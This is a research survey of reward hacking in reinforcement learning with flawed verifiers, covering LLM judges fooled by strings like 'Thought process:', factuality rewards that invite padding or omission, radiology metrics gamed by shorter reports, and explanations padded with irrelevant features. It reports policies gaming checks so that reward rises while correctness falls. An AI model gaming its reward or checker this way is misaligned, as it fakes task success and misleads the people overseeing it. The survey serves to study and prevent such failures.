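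Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their exploit when a training run failed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs ended up as "Thought process:".

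Zhao and colleagues then gave the judge such phrases as complete answers to questions from many subjects. It accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time and a single blank space 49.7% of the time. A policy that solves fewer than two thirds of such questions would get more reward by writing "Thought process:" than by attempting them. The same comparison of rewards probably explains why a "python" trigger that worked half the time was harmless.

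Models can also exploit fixed rules. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the program checks only whether the response labels each example correctly. Models trained on this reward often listed the labels one by one without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. During training, the reward and true performance diverged from about step 250. Rule-based answer checkers in mathematics resist exploitation because it is hard to produce a matching final answer without solving or remembering the problem, but a program that tests something easier to imitate lacks that protection.

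### When reward rises and correctness falls

These cases show that a policy can collapse while its reward rises, but not under what conditions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions for such a collapse under gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The paper assumes that the verifier does not change and accepts every correct response, so only false positives can do damage.

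Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then a(1 − h), and it falls whenever

a · (dh/dt) > (1 − h) · (da/dt)

The right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass. The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of the passing responses are wrong. Suppose a policy starts with an acceptance rate of a = 0.50 and an error share of h = 0.30 among accepted responses, so 35% of its responses are correct. If a rises to 0.60 and h rises to 0.50, the reward goes up by ten percentage points, but the share of correct responses falls to 30%.

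Whether h grows depends on how the three groups of responses are connected inside the model. For each group, take the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that group more probable, and write s_C for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. The share of errors grows exactly when

(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + h |s_H − s_C|² > 0

The first product is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For instance, if a checker reads only the end of an answer, learning to get the ending right might help careless answers more than careful ones. When the product is negative, learning the task counteracts the errors. The other term is never negative and grows with h, so errors that are already common are reinforced more strongly.

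The starting value of h therefore matters, and a checker's error rate does not determine it. Suppose a checker accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy solves half of the problems, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves one problem in twenty, about 49% are wrong. A checker that is fairly safe on easy problems can therefore be dangerous on hard ones.

In small simulations, Moya and colleagues found that correctness rose throughout when h started at 0.1, rose and then fell when h started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when h started at 0.5. These thresholds may not hold for language models.

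Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. This outcome was likely because they had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the verifier would accept. The experiment shows how completely training can favour an error that the model already makes, but it does not measure how often a model would find such an error on its own.

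Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The prompts, responses and rewards would look the same if every accepted response were correct, so more logging from the same verifier does not help. Developers need outside information about which answers are right, such as audits of a sample of responses.

### One wrong answer accepted on many problems

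A policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem can affect its responses to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines how this sharing affects false positives, the errors a checker accepts. It starts from a known result about training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The best possible policy under that penalty raises the probability of every accepted response to a problem by the same factor, so the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers stays the same. In theory, training would then only inherit the original model's errors, but the ratio does not stay fixed when problems share parameters.

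Li and colleagues used a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. The model had to solve 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. On each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer, so the error rate was always the same. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64.

Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers on the average problem. Training cut this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share after training was 16.0% and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

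The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% is weak evidence by itself, since one of the ten runs collapsed and the median run finished below the starting level. Other training settings gave a clearer result. With GRPO, the share rose by about 66 percentage points when all problems accepted the same wrong answer, and fell by about 10 when each accepted a different one. To test whether shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference.

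A short calculation shows why. Let V be the policy's average pass rate and u the share of problems that accept a particular wrong answer. GRPO and similar methods compare each reward with the average. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its reward is 1 − V above average, and where the verifier rejects it, its reward is V below. If the model is equally likely to give the answer on every problem, the overall push is

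u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When the pass rate is 50%, training promotes a wrong answer that the checker accepts on 60% of problems, but it suppresses the same answer once the pass rate reaches 70%. The formula does not include the checker's overall false-positive rate. In practice, the model gives a wrong answer more often on some problems than on others, so the effect depends on how much of its tendency to give that answer falls on problems where the checker accepts it. Li and colleagues also found other influences of about the same size, and the direction of the change sometimes depended on the learning rate. The formula therefore indicates the direction of one influence but does not forecast the overall change.

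One experiment compared two repairs to a checker that accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one the same for every problem and the other different from problem to problem. Removing the shared error left accuracy at 98.7%, while removing the same number of varying errors left it at 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The training reward was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so it would not have revealed the difference.

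This account fits several of the earlier results. Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted "python" on every problem, so no problem discouraged that answer. "Thought process:" worked on about two thirds of questions. In Zhang's runs with incomplete unit tests, the undetected bugs were specific to particular problems, and the policy did not learn to exploit them. Li and colleagues offer the account only as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely these exploits were shared inside the larger models. Their own model had about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers.

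### How the conflicting findings fit together

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors determines the kind of outcome training has, while the error rate determines how severe that outcome is. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly delay learning. Errors tied to particular problems, which the policy cannot spread to other problems by changing its wording, either do little harm or lower accuracy gradually.

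Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from studying different errors. Plesner et al. and Lv et al. flipped rewards at random and found that training tolerated the mistakes. Gupta and Joshi contrast these experiments with a study that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. In that study, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These losses are much smaller than the collapse under "python", but averaging over more problems does not remove them, because the reference for a given problem is wrong every time.

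Plesner and colleagues recommend checkers with high precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend a high J, a measure that also falls when the checker rejects correct answers. If errors are random, choosing between these recommendations involves a trade-off. If a model can exploit the errors, neither measure is a sufficient warning when developers check it only before training. In the example with "python" in 1% of wrong responses, J was 0.99, and precision would be about 96% if a fifth of all responses were correct.

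Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring errors on the policy's own responses at both the start and end of training. They cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, and they treat a similar decline in the rejection rate during training as a hypothesis for checkers that do have reference answers.

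The evidence for these conclusions is narrow. Nearly all the training studies in the survey use Qwen models, rarely with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results come from a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Results from one model may not carry over to another, because a policy can exploit an error only if it can produce outputs that trigger it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, the "python" trigger had no effect because the model never wrote the word during training and so never received the false reward.

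## Do models rewarded for extracted claims and findings become more accurate?

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics or code, where a checker looks at one answer or a few tests. A biography or an X-ray report contains many statements, so a reward for it has to count how many are right. A policy can raise this reward without becoming more accurate, either by adding statements that easily earn credit or by leaving out ones that might not earn it. Researchers have seen both, sometimes with the same kind of metric.

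### Three ways to extract and check claims

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all split a response into short claims, retrieve evidence for each one, and use a language model to check whether the evidence supports it. They differ mainly in which claims they keep.

The metric FActScore keeps every claim it extracts. Min and colleagues designed the extraction for biographies, where nearly every sentence states a fact. It suits other kinds of text less well, because no source can support an opinion such as "this is her most moving novel", so FActScore would count it as an error.

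SAFE also rewrites vague references so that each claim can stand alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name, and then discards claims irrelevant to the prompt. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), VeriScore's developers argue that the relevance check also removes many claims worth verifying.

VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It processes each sentence in context, so it needs no separate rewriting step. But it does not check relevance, so a true claim about the wrong subject gets full credit.

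A true claim also looks the same as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. And none of the three metrics has a list of what a complete answer should contain. Researchers therefore often estimate recall with a fixed number K, such as the median number of claims in a set of responses. For a response with T claims, of which S are supported:

P = S/T, R = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

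Suppose K is 20 and a response makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported. Precision is 0.90, recall is 0.45 and F1@K is 0.60. If the response then adds 20 true claims about something else, F1@K rises to 0.98. The recall term discourages short answers, but it also increases the benefit of padding.

### A reward for supported claims

VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel, and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A response in the wrong format gets −1. Any other response gets

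r = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims. The second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a language model prefers the response to the original model's response, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to protect relevance and general quality.

On its own, the first term rewards padding. A response with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 9/11, or 0.82. If the policy adds 20 true but off-topic claims, the score rises to 29/31, or 0.94, even though the original ten claims, including the wrong one, are unchanged. In general, an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of passing the check exceeds the current S/(1 + T). At 0.82, a specific fact about an obscure person may be too risky to include, but a general fact about that person's profession is almost always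 safe.

A model did nearly this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it said that he is an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues then trained with different combinations of the three terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

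| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

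Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the responses lost more comparisons than they won. Adding a reward for detail raised precision further, which is surprising if more detail means more risk of error. Chen and colleagues examined the responses and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant. Rewarding relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

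This protection against padding is limited. With μ = 0.1, losing the comparison lowers a response's reward by at most 0.1. In the example above, 20 off-topic claims raise the first term by 0.117, so adding them would increase the reward even if it turned a certain win into a certain loss. With 13 or fewer such claims, the same loss would outweigh the gain. A larger detail term rewards padding more, since with λ = 0.1 the same 20 claims add another 0.11. That fits the last row of the table, where the win rate is below 50% again.

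How much more truthful the model became is less clear. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning accounts for 10.9 points of the main version's 23.1-point gain. Training and testing both used VeriScore, though with different language models inside it, and nobody checked the responses by hand because of the cost. A policy that had learned which claims VeriScore tends to accept would show the same rise in precision.

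### Leaving out what might be wrong

A model can also raise its precision by saying less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-14B with two kinds of factuality reward. One is a truthfulness score, the average rating a small model gives the claims in a response. The other depends on how many facts from a checklist a response states correctly and how many it contradicts. To build the checklist for each question, the researchers sampled eight responses from the untrained model, extracted the claims and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported.

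| Factuality reward | Recall (LongWiki) | Precision (LongWiki) | Win rate (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

LongWiki and LongFact are benchmarks that call for long factual answers. A model rewarded only for truthfulness made few mistakes but left out almost half of what it had previously covered. Rewarding only the checklist kept recall high but did not improve precision. Combining the two rewards improved both precision and recall. The win rates near 95% are less impressive than they look because the opponent was a base model without instruction training, prompted with ten examples.

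Li and colleagues' policy covered less, while Chen and colleagues' policy padded its answers, although both rewards averaged over claims. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues also penalised excessive length. Dropping doubtful claims raises the average without risking that penalty, whereas adding safe claims makes the answer longer.

### Five methods on a common benchmark

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods, including Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. FLAME and FactAlign also score claims in long responses, but train the model on fixed sets of preferred and rejected responses. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers, and give some credit for admitting ignorance.

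Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FactAlign's released model did beat the model it started from, by 2.68 points of F1@100. The gain is believable because the model made about as many claims as before, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When they retrained a smaller model by the same method, but without the general-purpose data in the original mixture, the score fell.

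KnowRL shows how rewarding refusals can produce a misleading gain in accuracy. A correct answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the policy is right with probability p, answering scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher when p is below two thirds. The released model's accuracy on 500 hard factual questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, as its developers had reported. But this accuracy excludes refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

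Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two sets of short questions and two sets of long-form prompts. No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. The results for 490 biographies show how little changed:

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained) | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
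| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH comes first because its supervised training on short reference answers cut its average biography from 274 words to 3. The only other significant gain was in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies, which was 0.017 above the untrained model's after irrelevant claims were removed. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25.

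In the last column, true claims that do not address the prompt no longer earn credit. This correction lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that answered at length, across the biographies and a second set of instructions. 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but off-prompt claims, which Amatya and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

Amatya and colleagues' figures do not establish that the reward caused the padding. Among the methods that wrote full biographies, the share with irrelevant claims ranged from 36% to 46%, with FactGRPO at the bottom of the range. The correction lowered FactGRPO's score on biographies by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On the other instructions, FactGRPO lost more than the untrained model, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. Amatya and colleagues do show that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims,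 as the formula implies. This gives the policy an incentive to pad but does not prove that it has learned to.

Amatya and colleagues probably trained FactGRPO too briefly to raise its reward much. They ran it for 400 steps, about 11% of the published run, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. Their reproduction cannot show what happens when the reward rises a lot, so it does not refute the gains that Chen and colleagues reported. They also trained each method only once and had to replace several components that the original developers had not released.

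The measurements also have problems. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it mostly errs by rejecting true claims, much like the rule-based checkers in mathematics. The language model that filtered for relevance was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. A difference of that size is larger than most of the effects the five methods are supposed to have.

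### Findings extracted from X-ray reports

Radiology offers a firmer reference, because every X-ray in the training data comes with a report by a radiologist. RadGraph F1 measures how many entities and relations a generated report shares with that reference. If the generated report yields g items, the reference r, and m of them match, then

F1 = 2m/(g + r)

Suppose both reports yield ten items and four match, so F1 is 8/20, or 0.40. An extra item raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above 0.20, half the current F1. The policy can therefore raise its score by deleting items that rarely match. Deleting five of the wrong ones would raise F1 to 8/15, or 0.53. The policy can also add items that often match. Adding four more stock phrases, three of them right, would raise the original F1 to 14/24, or 0.58. Grammar and connecting words yield no items, so they do not affect the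 score.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) saw a policy take the first route. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with four different rewards.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
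| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |

CheXbert F1 checks whether the two reports agree on 14 standard labels, such as pneumonia or fracture. GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors, and none of the runs trained on it. RadCliQ combines several metrics, including RadGraph F1. BERTScore compares meaning word by word, and GLEU counts shared phrases.

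Training on RadGraph F1 more than halved the length of the reports and improved only RadGraph F1. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it was a poor way to raise the score, since each of the other rewards raised RadGraph F1 several times as much. The reward was a different variant of the metric from the one in the table, which may account for part of the gap. The policy probably learned to delete doubtful findings because that is easier than adding correct ones, which requires reading the image better.

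*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example of the second route. The reference describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. A coherent report with the same content in different words, such as "cardiac silhouette is unremarkable", has a RadGraph F1 of 0.500. A string of repeated keywords that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.750. The string scores higher because it uses the reference's vocabulary, whereas the metric gives no credit for some of the coherent report's synonyms.

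The keyword string exploits the formula by repeating words from the reference, so its items will almost certainly match. A policy in training exploits the same formula but cannot see the reference, so deleting a finding it is unsure about is safer than keeping it. The policy could still learn to list the stock phrases of a normal report, which often match.

Guo and colleagues offer the string as an illustration, not as the output of a model trained on RadGraph F1. When they trained a model on that reward, its other scores rose slightly. BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, rose from 0.118 to 0.123, which would be unlikely if the model had written strings of keywords. They penalized drift from the original model about ten times as strongly as Gundersen and colleagues did, and also removed very short reports from the training data. Either choice may have prevented the collapse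 in length.

### Combining clinical rewards

A short report that scores well on RadGraph F1 scores badly on metrics that penalize leaving out the rest of the text, so a reward that combines these metrics reduces the gain from writing short reports. Training with RadCliQ, a combined reward, improved every metric that Gundersen and colleagues measured, including GREEN.

*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) used the sum of RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and RaTE, a metric based on medical entities, as the reward. Normal X-rays far outnumber abnormal ones, so a model can earn a moderate reward by reporting that nothing is wrong. A general-purpose model that started reinforcement learning without first learning to imitate radiologists' reports often did this, and it averaged only 0.174 over seven clinical metrics.

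Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 0.440. Adding ordinary GRPO afterwards lowered the score to 0.423, while a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation raised it to 0.453, so the same combined reward helped or hurt depending on the algorithm. The best result, 0.472, came from correcting half of the sampled reports with sentences from the reference before scoring them. GREEN also rose, from 0.358 to 0.383, although it was not part of the reward. RadGraph F1 fell from 0.294 to 0.284 despite being part of the reward.

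The order of the rewards can also matter. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with a model that scored 0.385 on CheXbert F1 and 0.094 on BLEU-4. Reinforcement learning on CheXbert F1 alone raised that score to 0.514 but lowered BLEU-4 to 0.046. Adding a word-overlap reward from the start gave a CheXbert F1 of 0.510 and a BLEU-4 of 0.081. Adding it only in a second phase gave 0.516 and 0.097, so the model kept the diagnostic gain and recovered its earlier overlap with radiologists' wording.

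Guo and colleagues had no such success with a very similar reward, based on the same kind of disease labels. Training collapsed early every time, which they attribute to the large differences in reward between responses to the same image. Lu and colleagues sampled eight reports per image instead of four and used a different labelling program, but neither group tested whether details like these explain the different results.

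Some single metrics also work well as rewards. BERTScore and GLEU did about as well as the combined metric RadCliQ. Guo and colleagues got their best results from BLEU-4 alone, which raised their disease-label F1 from 0.474 to 0.506. This is surprising, because training on ROUGE, another word-overlap metric, made summaries unreadable. BLEU-4 probably worked because X-ray reports are formulaic, so two reports that share phrases usually share findings. BLEU-4 and the disease labels agreed on whether a response was better or worse than its group in 75.6% of cases before reinforcement learning and 80.5% afterwards.

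Lu and colleagues warn that most words in a report are template text with little diagnostic content, so a reward for overlap may give little weight to a rare but serious finding. The averages above would not reveal this problem. GREEN is also an imperfect measure, because longer reports tend to score higher on it, which may explain why BERTScore and GLEU came out slightly ahead of RadCliQ. The evidence that these models became more accurate is stronger than in open-ended writing, because scores that were not part of the reward improved too. But those scores are also automatic, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may judge the reports differently.

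### Learned scorers of reasoning steps

Solutions to mathematics problems seldom come with a reference for every step. Developers can instead train a neural network, called a process reward model, to rate each step, usually by how likely it is to be correct. They then turn the ratings into a process reward.

Even if every rating is accurate, adding or averaging the ratings can encourage padding, and multiplying them can encourage omission. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each rated 0.9, and the policy adds five harmless restatements rated 0.95. The sum of the ratings rises from 9 to 13.75, and the average from 0.900 to 0.917. The product falls from 0.35 to 0.27, but the policy could raise it to 0.59 by instead leaving out five of the original ten steps.

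The ratings are inaccurate and can depend on style. In one experiment with a learned step scorer, 43% of the reward that a policy had gained in training vanished when researchers rephrased its solutions, so that part of the gain came from wording. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better mathematics, because a scorer can also overrate a wrong step however it is phrased. Yuan and colleagues found that a general-purpose step scorer was poor at detecting unsound solutions, which leaves a policy many scoring errors to exploit.

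In another run, the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems, and a simple program could have checked the final answers. This failure differs from the factuality experiments, where most of the trained models stayed close to their starting point.

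## Which extraction errors do harm when the true reasons are known?

Nobody could compute the true reward for biographies and X-ray reports. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where software can compute it for every response. They trained a model on a flawed reward and scored the same responses with the correct one, so they could see when the two rewards diverged.

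The task is to explain access decisions. An AI agent asks to use a tool, for instance to email a file, and an access policy allows or blocks the request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role, and each feature has only a few possible values. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to run the policy on all of them. The language model receives a request, the policy's rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. An extractor then matches words and phrases to find the features that the explanation cites.

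### Minimal sufficient reasons

A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the decision regardless of the other features' values. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) gives an early definition and applies it to school admissions, where a poor entrance exam and a poor grade average can together guarantee rejection. One decision can have several such reasons, and *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that there are sometimes very many.

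*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same group, describes a case in which a policy blocks an analyst's request to email credentials to a public website. One rule forbids using an outbound tool to send credentials to a public or unknown domain, so the minimal sufficient reason for the block is the combination of the tool, the destination and the presence of credentials. The request also contains personal data, and the session has two earlier violations, but neither fact is needed to force the block. The destination and the credentials would not be sufficient without the tool, because the policy would allow some other tools.

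Let E be the set of features that an explanation cites, m a minimal sufficient reason, and U the set of all features that belong to at least one such reason. The true reward is an F1 score:

P = |E ∩ U| / |E|, R = the largest value of |E ∩ m| / |m| over all m, F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In the email example, an explanation that cites exactly the three needed features scores 1. One that cites only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so it scores 0.80. One that cites eight features, including all three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

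A reward for sufficiency reverses the order of the last two explanations. The one with eight features gets the full reward because those features force the decision, while the one with two features gets less because they do not. If a policy writes both explanations in the same group, training on sufficiency favours the padded one.

The true reward also leaves some padding unpenalized. If a decision has two separate minimal reasons of two features each, an explanation that cites all four features scores 1, although either pair would have been enough. The formula depends only on which features appear, so an explanation can contradict itself without losing credit.

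### Training on seven flawed verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven flawed versions of the verifier, each with one change. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps with each version, comparing explanations within groups of eight, as GRPO does. The model had already learned to write explanations through supervised fine-tuning, and scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The table gives its true reward after reinforcement learning on 96 requests under four access policies that it had not trained on. Where a setting has two figures, they come from two random seeds.

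| Verifier | What it does | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Computes the true reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Scores how far the cited features force the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | Reverses whether each feature counts as cited, with this probability | 0.821 |
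| Extraction noise, 15% | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | The same | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features, such as flags for personal and financial data | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses Claude Haiku to extract the cited features | 0.865 |

The two exact runs differ by 0.067, so small differences in the table mean little. Their average, 0.871, is the benchmark for the other runs. Arunkumar and colleagues sort the results into four patterns: padding, starvation, dilution and no harm.

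The sufficiency verifier rewarded padding, where an explanation cites features that did not matter. In the first sufficiency run, the flawed reward reached 0.940 on the test requests while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second run. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and it received 1.00 from the sufficiency verifier but a true reward of 0.55. The recall-only verifier had the same effect, with a final score of 0.974 against a true reward of 0.692. Unlike the biographies padded with true claims, these explanations did not get longer. In the first sufficiency run they shrank from 65 words to 57, so monitoring length alone would have missed the padding.

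The outcome-only verifier soon gave every explanation full marks because they all stated the right decision. The eight rewards in a group were then equal, which starved the model of a training signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The true reward ended at 0.714, close to where it started. Better access to the right answer could not have helped, because the prompt already contains the decision.

**Dilution.** Extraction noise left some signal in every step but made it less accurate. The error rates are per feature, so the share of explanations with at least one error is much higher. With ten features, that share is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) at a 5% error rate, 80% at 15%, and 97% at 30%. The per-feature rates are therefore not comparable with the share of whole outcome rewards that Plesner and colleagues flipped at random.

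The runs at 15% and 30% noise ended below the starting score, so the noise did more than slow learning. The training method matters too. An earlier version, with a higher learning rate, groups of four and no limit on the size of each update, collapsed to 0.083 at 15% noise. That version was fragile even without noise, since one run with the exact reward fell to 0.401. Both scores come from only eight test requests, but such a small sample can't explain drops this large.

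Three of the errors did little or no harm. The outdated policy gave scores far too low, 0.619 at the end of one run when the true reward was 0.875. The model still learned as well as with the exact reward, because training subtracts each group's mean score, which cancels any error that lowers every score in the group by the same amount. Deleting one rule had little effect on which explanation scored higher, even when the deletion changed the decision for 10% of all possible requests. Coarse categories also mostly preserved the ranking, although one of the two runs lost 0.065, slightly more than the 0.05 limit Arunkumar and colleagues had set for harmless errors.

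The language-model judge did no measurable harm either, but this was a single run. The judge only decided which features an explanation cited, and a program then compared them with the exact list of reasons. The result therefore supports using a language model as an extractor, but provides little evidence about judges that must also decide whether a reason is good.

### Predicting harm before training

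Arunkumar and colleagues wanted to predict these patterns without training a model. They used templates to write test explanations for 60 requests, so they knew which features each explanation cited. Some cited a complete minimal reason, some half of one, some all ten features, and some only irrelevant features. Others gave no reason or gave the wrong decision.

They first computed each verifier's selection error, the probability that it gives the worse of two test explanations a higher score. Only pairs with different true rewards are included, and a tie counts as half an error. A verifier that ignores the reasons should have an error near 0.5, which is chance level.

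They also computed the signed gap, which is the average difference between the verifier's score and the true reward. The gap is positive when the verifier is optimistic and negative when it is pessimistic. In the next table, the loss is the exact runs' average true reward, 0.871, minus the run's true reward after training, so a negative loss means that the run beat that average.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with a signal | Loss |
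|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.158 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.179 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.230 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.051 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.006 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | −0.003, 0.031 |
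| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.027, 0.065 |

Verifiers with a low selection error did little harm, whatever the sign of their gap. Among those with a high selection error, optimistic verifiers led to padding and pessimistic ones to dilution. Starvation also depends on how often all rewards in a group are equal, which takes a short trial run to measure. The boundary between dilution and no harm is unclear. The judge and 5% noise have nearly the same selection error and gaps of the same sign, and their losses differ by less than those of the two exact runs.

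Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the 13 runs:

loss ≈ β s u

The predicted value is β × s × u, where s is the selection error, u is the share of steps with a signal, and β is a constant equal to 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the observed 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half of the observed 0.158.

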